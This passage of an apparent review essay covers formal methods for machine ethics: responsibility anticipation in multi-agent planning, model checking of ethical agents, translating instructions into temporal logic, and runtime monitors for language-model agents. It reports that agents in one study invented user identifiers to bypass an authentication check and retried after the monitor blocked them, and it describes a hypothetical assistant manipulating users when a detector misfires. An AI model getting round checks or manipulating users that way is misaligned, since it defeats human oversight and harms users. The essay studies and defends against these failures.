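| A | all but the floor | all but the litter | all but the windows | floor, litter, windows |
| B | plants, bins, windows | plants, bins, windows | plants, bins, windows | litter, floor |
| C | floor only | litter only | windows only | all five |

Parker and colleagues assess one outcome at a time and judge each strategy by its worst outcome, because combining failures from different outcomes can make the strategy that completes more tasks look worse. For example, strategy A always completes four tasks and strategy B always completes three, yet B has the shorter list of possible failures. A's list has three failures, but only one of them can happen in any outcome.

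They also require that the failures could have been avoided together. If Anna could have watered the plants or emptied the bins, but not both, and she did neither, she is responsible for one failure or the other but not for the pair. An accuser has to name a particular strategy that she could have used, and can hold her responsible only for what would have been different under it.

Anna may have an excuse. She can answer an accusation by pointing to something else Ben could have done, in which case her own choice would have turned out better than the one her accuser names. If she has no such answer, her responsibility is inexcusable. The paper proves three results that connect these ideas to standard decision theory:

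- A strategy minimises passive responsibility exactly when it minimises regret, meaning the largest shortfall from what the agent could have achieved given what the others did.
- A strategy minimises inexcusable responsibility exactly when no other strategy dominates it, meaning that none is always at least as good and sometimes better.
- At least one strategy always does both.

These results partly answer the objection that an agent might avoid blame at the expense of the outcome. An agent that minimises both kinds of responsibility never chooses a strategy when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. It also takes into account credit for the values its choice satisfied.

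Agents can still be too cautious. In this version of the theory, they can react to what they see, so a car at the junction can wait until the other has crossed and then go. If avoiding a collision ranks above crossing, this strategy minimises both kinds of responsibility, because moving any earlier risks an avoidable collision. But if both cars adopt it, each waits for the other forever.

Parker and colleagues acknowledge another problem with worst-case regret. Suppose Ben has ten options. One strategy completes all five tasks under nine of them and two tasks under the tenth, while another completes three tasks under the nine and all five under the tenth. The first strategy falls short by at most three tasks and the second by at most two, so an agent that minimises regret picks the second, although the first is better in nine cases out of ten. Without probabilities, the model cannot take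 this into account. For some applications, Parker and colleagues suggest minimising only inexcusable responsibility, which would allow either strategy.

### A test in random games

The evidence on whether these ideas improve decisions comes from one small experiment. *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (Parker, 2023) paired simulated agents in one-step games. Each agent had four actions, and for every pair of actions the program randomly decided which of four values the outcome satisfied. Each pair of agents played 100,000 games.

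In one version, both agents gave the values the same weights (40, 10, 0 and −50). In another, the value that mattered most to one agent was worth nothing to the other. Plain regret counts each avoidable failure separately, while "consistent regret" counts only failures that the agent could have avoided all at once, as in the example of the plants and bins.

| Method | Same weights, partner uses same method | Same weights, random partner | Different weights, partner uses same method | Different weights, random partner |
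|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 9.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 |
| Pessimistic | 14.6 | 12.3 | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| Regret | 19.5 | 13.1 | 19.0 | 13.3 |
| Consistent regret | 21.9 | 13.7 | 20.3 | 13.7 |
| Joint planner | 48.5 | | 44.4 | |

Two agents acting at random score about zero on average, because the weights cancel out. Optimism works best when the agents want the same things, because both aim for the same outcome. Optimistic agents still score well below a joint planner, presumably because several outcomes often tie for best and each agent aims for a different one. When the agents' values differ or the partner acts at random, minimising consistent regret usually does better than optimism. Joint planning has its largest advantage when the agents' values differ, where it scores 44.4, more than twice as much as any other method. Agents that can communicate therefore have a strong reason to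 plan together. Parker describes the experiment as preliminary, since it covers only two agents and single actions in random worlds.

### Responsibility as a synthesis problem

Computer scientists already have methods for building a strategy automatically from a temporal formula, which they call synthesis. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025), in *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, show that questions about responsibility reduce to questions about three kinds of strategy from that field:

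- A winning strategy achieves its goal whatever the environment does.
- A dominant strategy achieves it in every case where any strategy could.
- A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly improves on, meaning that no other succeeds in all the same cases and at least one more.

An agent is actively responsible for an outcome exactly when its strategy is winning for that outcome and another strategy would have left a chance of avoiding it. An agent risks weak passive responsibility for an outcome exactly when its strategy is not dominant for avoiding it, and strong passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort for avoiding it. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) calls the strong form "inexcusable passive responsibility" because the agent has no excuse.

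An agent can always avoid strong responsibility by following a best-effort strategy, since one always exists. Avoiding weak responsibility requires a dominant strategy, which rarely exists. When one does, every best-effort strategy is dominant, so De Giacomo and colleagues recommend always choosing a best-effort strategy.

In their example, an agent has to make sure that a plant receives water exactly once, but it may rain. If the agent has only three strategies, the results are:

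| Strategy | Succeeds if | Weak responsibility for failure | Strong responsibility for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the morning | it does not rain | possible | no |
| Never water | it rains exactly once | possible | no |
| Water day and night | never | possible | possible |

The strong form rules out overwatering but does not favour watering in the morning over never watering. An agent that lets the plant die in a drought has an excuse, because it might have rained. One possible case is enough for an excuse, however unlikely that case is. Which excuses the agent has also depends on how the designer describes the environment. If the designer specifies that it will stay dry, the agent loses this excuse, because never watering always fails and watering in the morning always succeeds.

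That description also takes a lot of computation to handle. Checking for any of these forms of responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the environment's specification, so the running time can grow as an exponential of an exponential. The problem is PSPACE-complete in the size of the formula that describes the outcome for active and weak passive responsibility, and 2EXPTIME-complete for strong passive responsibility. The running time is only polynomial in the size of the agent's strategy. The paper gives algorithms that match these bounds but does not test them on examples of realistic size.

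### Dividing responsibility into shares

The definitions so far determine whether an agent is responsible, but not how responsible it is. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors.

In one example, two cars approach an icy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. If both brake, car 1 fails to stop with probability 0.2 and car 2 with probability 0.6, so the probability of a crash is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Suppose neither brakes, so a crash is certain. The probability of a crash is then higher by 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, and this increase is divided between the two cars.

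To find the shares, we start from the case in which both cars do their best to avoid a crash, then switch them to their actual behaviour one at a time. Each switch raises the probability of a crash, and a car's share is its average contribution over the possible orders:

| Order | Added by car 1 | Added by car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1 switches first | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 |
| Car 2 switches first | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
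| **Average** | **0.64** | **0.24** |

Car 1 has the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping. If both cars brake and still crash, neither is responsible. Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the probability, that agents who contribute equally have equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference has a share of zero.

This is reasonable if nobody could have made the cars brake better. But suppose car 2's brakes are bad because its owner never had them serviced. If the brakes failed completely, the same calculation would give car 1 a share of 0.8 and car 2 a share of zero, so the owner's neglect would shift all the responsibility to car 1. To avoid this, the model has to start early enough to include the decision not to service the brakes.

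An agent's share of responsibility also depends on how the designer describes the outcome. Mu and Najib state that an agent's responsibility for "A or B" is never more than its responsibility for A plus its responsibility for B, but their proof reverses an inequality, and the claim can fail. Suppose a robot can carry two vases by either of two routes, and each vase has a 50% chance of breaking on either route. On the first route, the vases break together or not at all. On the second, exactly one always breaks. A robot that takes the second route has no responsibility for either vase, because each is equally likely to break on the first. But the probability that at least one vase breaks is 1 on the second route and 0.5 on the first, so the robot's responsibility for that outcome is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

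Mu and Najib add each agent's share of responsibility to a temporal logic for strategies and prove that model checking the logic is in PSPACE. An agent can also subtract its share, multiplied by a weight, from its expected reward. The paper describes how to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. This computation is also in PSPACE if the goal is to reach or avoid certain states. The weight determines how much reward an agent will give up to reduce its responsibility, so a designer has to decide how many minutes of delay a given share is worth.

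*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) uses a program to assign similar numbers to the states of a single system instead of to agents. The purpose is to help engineers locate bugs, which requires no view about who deserves blame.

### Does causing a harm justify blame?

In the toy-sharing framework, an agent is blameworthy for any violation it causes, even though people usually consider what someone knew and intended before blaming them. Later work is more careful. Parker and colleagues (2023) define an "agentive" version of responsibility that requires knowledge, and describe it as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. De Giacomo and colleagues likewise treat causation as necessary for legal and moral responsibility, and Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

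The knowledge requirement matters only for active responsibility, where the agent must have been able to foresee that its plan would guarantee the outcome from every starting state it considered possible. For passive and contributive responsibility, the agent only has to consider the outcome possible. In this model it always does, because it knows what everyone can do and never rules out the true starting state. Suppose a robot leaves the bin because a colleague has emptied it every evening for a year, and tonight the colleague is ill. The robot is just as responsible as one that knew about the illness. Parker and colleagues accept that "reasonably likely" would be a better test than "possible", but their model has no probabilities.

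None of these definitions includes intention either. A robot that blocks a doorway to trap someone and one that stops there to let a trolley pass can count as equally responsible for the delay. This may not matter much when a robot is choosing a plan, since it should avoid causing harm in either case. It matters more if people use the same calculation afterwards to decide whom to punish.

### When the others want something else

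Grandi and colleagues plan to relax the assumption that agents share a value base in later work. This assumption is natural for a team of robots from one hospital, but less so for a robot and two children. If Adam wants every toy for himself, optimistic comparison misleads Rob, because the best case depends on Adam's cooperation. In Parker's experiment, when the agents' values differed, the average score fell from 33.2 to 19.0 for two optimistic agents, but only from 21.9 to 20.3 for two agents that minimised consistent regret.

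The coordination theorem also depends on everyone wanting the same goal and avoiding responsibility for its failure. A single driver who doesn't care about collisions removes the guarantee. The other drivers still have a weaker guarantee, because a car that stays where it is cannot be responsible for a collision at the junction, whoever else is driving.

The 2024 paper by Parker and colleagues depends less on agents agreeing about values. It also assumes shared values for simplicity, but Anna knows nothing about Ben's values and considers everything he could do, so her calculation would be the same if his values were different. As a result, she also guards against behaviour that no real customer would choose. Mu and Najib let each agent have its own rewards, but they still measure responsibility for an outcome they assume everyone wants to avoid. If one resident wants the ward's windows open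 and another wants them shut, someone has to decide which outcome counts as the harm before anyone can divide the responsibility for it.

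## Does a successful proof show that the agent will act ethically?

Once people have settled which outcomes count as harm, a model checker can prove that a modelled agent avoids them. We can use the proof to predict how a real robot will behave only if the formula expresses the value people had in mind, the model matches the world, the software correctly detects the facts that the formula's symbols stand for, and the system in use is the one that engineers modelled. Any of these conditions can fail while the proof remains valid.

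### How a valid proof can mislead

A formula can miss its intended meaning by a single letter. One requirement in *Formal Raising* is that when a system detects a threat to someone's life, help must follow within the next two steps. The paper writes this in the style of the Property Specification Language (PSL), which chip designers use:

always (life_threat_detected -> next_a[1..2](assistance))

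In PSL, *next_a* requires the condition at every step of the window, while *next_e* requires it at one step or more. The printed formula is therefore equivalent to X assistance ∧ XX assistance, but the requirement is X assistance ∨ XX assistance. A robot that calls an ambulance at the first step and has nothing left to do at the second violates the formula.

The model can fail to match the world even when the formulas are right. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to grasp a piece of space debris and draw it closer without a collision. Its engineers formalised 20 requirements, proved properties of the software, and ran monitors in simulation and on a physical testbed. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation exceeded what the hardware could do. Similarly, the e-pucks saved both "humans" about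 a third as often as the grid model predicted.

An error in detecting the symbols is harder to notice. *Formal Raising* describes a hypothetical assistant that can either pressure a user with misleading emotional appeals or present the facts and leave the decision to the user. Its checker ranks the honest option higher because the other violates properties called "autonomy" and "non-manipulation". But a separate component has to recognise the manipulation. If that component labels the emotional appeal as harmless, the two options tie. The proposal allows a non-ethical objective, such as how many users follow the advice, to break the tie, and the assistant might then manipulate people without violating any property in the model.

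Finally, the proof may be about a different program from the one in use. The e-pucks ran a Python program with a weighted sum, but Dennis and colleagues proved their results about the version they rebuilt in Java, with its strict filter. The original weights happened to give human safety the same priority as the filter did. If somebody later increased the weight on reaching the target, the robots might drive past a person in danger, even though the proofs would still hold for the Java version.

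Engineers can look for such mismatches by comparing the results of several methods. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot that should hand table legs to a person only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. They combined formal verification, simulated tests and physical experiments, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others. This can reveal errors that no single method would find, but nobody has yet scaled it up beyond narrow tasks like this one.

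### Correct reasoning and correct rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that researchers can prove about an ethical agent.

- **Correct implementation.** The agent applies its ethical theory properly. Usually this means that it always chooses the option that the theory counts as least unethical. The proofs about the Asimov governor are of this kind.
- **Correct choice in chosen scenarios.** People decide what the agent should do in a particular situation, and the checker confirms that it does so. The situation can be broad, such as any fire at any time of day, or as specific as an aircraft with four possible landing sites.

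The distinction corresponds to the one software engineers make between verification (building the system correctly) and validation (building the correct system). Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, also list "sanity checks", which test whether the agent respects legal constraints and overriding safety concerns.

Scenario checks can expose gaps in a policy. In Dennis and Fisher's landing example, landing in the field with power lines or on the public road violates only the principle against damaging property, so their four-principle policy ranks the two sites equally. But landing in the field also endangers objects on the ground, possibly including other aircraft. Anyone who saw that the aircraft could choose either site would probably ask for a more detailed policy, like the one in the 2013 paper.

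Both kinds of property are needed because nobody can specify the right answer to every moral problem. For example, people disagree about many versions of the trolley problem. One response is to ask stakeholders, the people with an interest in the system, to approve the rules and priorities it will use. The system would then be "correct by construction" and need no further verification.

Dennis and Fisher reject this argument because of their own experience with the smart home that would not evacuate. Each line of its model looked reasonable, and the problem arose only when the principle of double effect was applied to all the lines together. The developers missed it, and they argue that many other people would have too. Rewriting the model in plain English would not have helped much, because readers would still have had to work out its consequences.

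More careful consultation might catch some of these errors. But Dennis and Fisher note that some systems may learn their users' values while in use, so there would be no final version to approve. They suggest such a system could recheck itself against standard scenarios and warn people if its users' preferences conflict with standard ethics.

Their argument is convincing against relying on approval of the rules alone. Scenario checks still depend on people's approval, but most people can judge whether a house should evacuate in a fire more easily than whether −1 is the right utility for *lights_on*. The main limitation of scenario checks is that somebody has to think of the scenarios. Both kinds of property also take the agent's beliefs as given, so neither tests whether the model matches the world or whether the symbols are detected correctly.

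### Values that change with the context

The smart home ran on JUNO, which Dennis and colleagues designed for values that depend on the situation. Each context has a guard formula that is true when the context applies and an update function that changes the ethical model. An update can set new utilities, change whether something counts as good or bad for a person, and add goals or background facts.

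In each cycle, JUNO updates its beliefs from what it perceives and resets to a default model. It then applies every update whose guard is true, passes the result to HERA, and carries out one of the actions HERA permits. This reset prevents last night's settings from accidentally persisting into the morning.

In one example, a system checks every ten minutes whether a light is on, and switches it off if the resulting state would have a utility above zero. Having the light off has a utility of +1 because it saves electricity. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people are normally asleep.

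| Context | Effect of switching the light off | Utility | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | saves electricity, room stays bright | 1 | switch off |
| Evening | saves electricity, room goes dark | 1 − 10 = −9 | leave on |
| Night | saves electricity, room goes dark | 1 + 0 = 1 | switch off |

The calculation is the same in all three contexts, and only the facts and utilities differ. However, if someone stays up reading, the light goes off within ten minutes. A later example in the same paper avoids this with a context whose guard is *night* ∧ *awake*, in which people do benefit from being able to see.

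Several contexts can apply at once, so Dennis and colleagues require that if two guards can be true together, their updates must agree wherever both set a value. The order in which JUNO applies the updates then makes no difference.

This condition prevents a specific context from overriding a more general one. Suppose the context *night* sets the utility of being able to see to 0, and *night* ∧ *awake* sets it to 10. Both guards are true when someone is awake at night, so the condition fails. The designer has to change the first guard to *night* ∧ ¬*awake*, and may have to add further conditions for every new exception. The condition covers only the values that updates set, so two contexts can satisfy it and still add goals that the house cannot achieve together. Dennis and colleagues leave the handling of conflicting contexts to future work.

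Their full case study is a house that can switch on lights, start a games console or begin an evacuation. When noisy children are disturbing a parent, the utilitarian agent starts the console whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian agent starts it only if the parent wants to wrap presents, because it may use the children as a means only if one of its goals also benefits them. The model assumes that the children benefit from the presents but not from the parent's television. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is debatable.

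To verify the house, the AJPF checker varied which guards were true and explored every possible sequence of contexts. The property was:

G(B fire → F D evacuate)

Here D means that the agent has attempted an action. This is the property that held for the utilitarian and Kantian agents. Dennis and colleagues published no state counts or running times for the two proofs.

The Kantian result also depends on utilitarian reasoning. The Kantian rule only rules out actions, so on a quiet evening it would give the house no reason to prefer switching on the lights to evacuating. The developers therefore used the utilitarian rule to choose among the permitted actions, and the proof covers the combination. The property sets no deadline, so an agent that waited an hour before evacuating would satisfy it. The proof is also only about fires, so the games console scenario, which involves how the house treats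 children, would need separate tests.

### Where the formulas come from

Few hospitals or households have the expertise to write such formulas, so researchers increasingly ask language models to translate ordinary instructions into them. The models seldom make syntax errors. Dantas and colleagues report that 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were well formed on the PDDL benchmark where so few had the right meaning. For LTL, one tool's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 86.11% when users could resolve ambiguities interactively.

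Models newer than GPT-4o still make translation errors. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested translators on three languages: LTL; Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities; and SpaTiaL, which adds spatial relations. They divided the instructions for each language into three levels of difficulty.

| Translator | Target language | Incorrect translations |
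|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, shown 20 examples | STL | 42.3%, 43.4% and 55.1%, from easiest to hardest |
| GPT-5.2, shown 20 examples | LTL | 50.3% to 64.9%, depending on difficulty |
| LLaMA-3-8B, trained for the task | SpaTiaL | 3.7%, 14.9% and 30.9%, from easiest to hardest |
| T5, trained for the task | STL and LTL benchmark | about 2% |

The small specialised model made far fewer errors than GPT-5.2, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. It did better perhaps partly because training teaches a model the benchmark's own conventions, in which case the 2% figure might not carry over to a hospital's rules. Some instructions also have no single right translation. The benchmark contains 114 instructions that appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas, so a translator would have to ask what the speaker meant.

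Wang and colleagues propose that a translator should decline to answer when its formula is unreliable. Their system translates the formula back into English and uses a language model to judge how well the result matches the original instruction. The system also generates five translations and measures how many are equivalent. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because 37.5% of GPT-5.2's consistent STL translations were still wrong. The system therefore combines the two measures into one score and accepts a formula only if the score is below a threshold.

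It sets this threshold using instructions whose correct formulas are known. The aim is to keep accepted errors within a chosen percentage of all instructions, including those the system declines. With a limit of 10%, the system accepted 34.7% of the STL translations. If errors reached that limit, 0.10/0.347, or about 29%, of the accepted formulas would be wrong. For LTL, GPT-5.2 made so many errors that the system declined every instruction at this limit.

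With *n* known translations, the system cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in a thousand requires at least 999 translations. The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the ones already translated. A hospital would therefore need a large set of its own requirements with correct formulas, and writing those formulas is the expert work that automatic translation was meant to avoid.

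Dantas and colleagues suggest another approach, in which a program searches for a case where two candidate translations give different verdicts. For example, "if the robot intrudes, it must apologise" could become either of these:

- G(intruded → F apologised)
- F intruded → F apologised

If the robot apologises at breakfast, intrudes at noon and never apologises again, the first formula is false on this trace and the second is true. Dantas and colleagues would return this difference to the language model as feedback, but a nurse could also decide which result is right without reading either formula.

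### Checking ethical properties during development

All the checks so far apply to a finished agent or to its proposed actions. *Formal Raising* would apply them throughout an AI system's development. It builds on model raising, an idea from Aydin and colleagues in which a language model would learn values from the start of training instead of after it has acquired most of its abilities. *Formal Raising* adds explicit properties that a program can check.

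Developers could use the results to make training examples from approved and rejected actions, include the properties in the training objective, remove bad actions before the system carries them out, and build harder lessons from cases in which values conflict.

The demonstration is a short C program that compares actions by the number of properties they violate, starting at the highest priority. This is essentially ETHAN's rule, plus strict rules that no ordinary priority can override. In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100) and lying violates truthfulness (priority 50), so the program selects the lie. It still records the lie as a violation, and it doesn't need a special exception for attackers.

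If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the ethical model does not rank either above the other. A teacher could then add a property or a new training example. This is more useful than breaking the tie arbitrarily, as most planners would.

The paper's examples are written by hand, and it does not report training a model in this way. A checker can prove that every training example is labelled correctly according to the ethical model, but a network trained on those examples may still behave differently in a new situation. *Formal Raising* acknowledges that preserving the exact meaning of strict rules during training remains difficult.

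### Agents built on large language models

Most methods for language-model agents avoid this problem by checking what the model produces. Three things are relatively easy to check:

- **A finished plan.** This is a single finite trace, so a program can evaluate an LTLf formula on it quickly.
- **A tool call.** A monitor inspects each action, such as a payment or a database query, just before the agent carries it out.
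- **The surrounding program.** Many agents follow a fixed workflow that determines when to call the model, use a tool or ask a person. A checker can treat the model as a component that might return anything, and prove that the workflow never makes a payment without approval.

None of these verifies the language model itself. That would require a proof that its outputs satisfy the formula for every possible input, and *Formal Raising* describes verifying the internals of arbitrary language models as unrealistic with current techniques. A proof about the workflow is valuable because it holds whichever model the developers use, but it does not cover choices the workflow leaves to the model, such as whether a message to a patient is honest.

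A proposition can also fail to match the facts it stands for. A rule in *Formal Raising* allows a dangerous action only if the proposition *authorized* is true. The paper requires that *authorized* become true only after a person has given valid permission, but the rule also depends on when it becomes false again. If the program never resets it, one approval permits every later dangerous action.

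Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, a tool that checks workflows before use. Among 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy on human approval. Such a tool requires a fixed workflow, but many agents choose their next step as they run. A monitor can supervise those agents, but it examines only the next action or the next few.

The evidence on monitors is mixed. Agent-C constrains a model while it is writing, so that each tool call satisfies temporal rules about the order of actions. On retail and airline tasks, it raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. In another study, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by agents built on two small open-weight models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The agents invented user identifiers to get past an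 authentication check, and when the monitor blocked one, they tried another.

Agent-C replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one, whereas the other monitor only blocks it. This may explain much of the difference, although the studies used different models and measured success differently. Temporal logic gives another reason not to rely on blocking. A monitor that can only stop actions can enforce a value like "never share medical records", but it can't make an agent fulfil one like "eventually apologise". Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain for seven of the nine main claims in their review, including those about monitors, because most rest on one or two studies.

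### Scale, speed and physical trials

The published results vary enormously in size:

| What the program checked | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ETHAN with an approaching aircraft | 54 states | 21 to 25 seconds per formula |
| Asimov governor with three tasks | 1,708,076 states | 64 to 76 hours per formula |
| Team of people and drones | about 7 × 10³⁸ states | 9.5 seconds for 31 formulas |
| AgentProof on agent workflows | up to 5,000 nodes | under 1 second |
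| Plans by language-model agents | 5 to 30 actions | varies by method |

The drone model is only a design, so the last row is more worrying for real agents. Software tasks can take hundreds of actions, and the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan.

Adding agents makes the problem even harder. Dantas and colleagues note that if agents remember everything they have observed but cannot see one another's full state, no algorithm can decide in general what a group of them can bring about. Language-model agents fit this description well, since they do not normally see each other's internal reasoning. A checker can still handle special cases, such as when the number of steps is limited.

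Physical trials of ethical agents have been small, like those with the NAO robot and the e-pucks. Farrell and colleagues describe 11 case studies of autonomous systems, several of them with physical robots, but most concern safety or reliability. In one, researchers used model checking to verify the decision rules of Care-O-bot, a household assistant in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. Another is a self-driving car project that is developing "moral traffic agents" to resolve conflicts between ambiguous rules and competing goals. Farrell and colleagues list moving from that project's abstract analysis to a full-scale system as an open problem.

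The clearest example of routine use in Dantas and colleagues' review is LlamaFirewall, which Meta runs in production. It checks for attempts to manipulate an agent, signs in the agent's reasoning that its goals have changed, and insecure code. On one benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. LlamaFirewall is useful protection against attacks, but it does not rank ethical values.

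Healthcare may be a more natural place to introduce explicit ethical rules, because clinicians already work with written protocols. DAISY, a robot-assisted system for emergency departments, applies rules that clinicians specified to patients' symptoms and vital signs to suggest diagnoses and tests. Its developers designed the reasoning so that others could examine and verify it, and a clinician makes the final decision. DAISY is still a proof of concept, and Farrell and colleagues list evaluation with real patients among its open problems.
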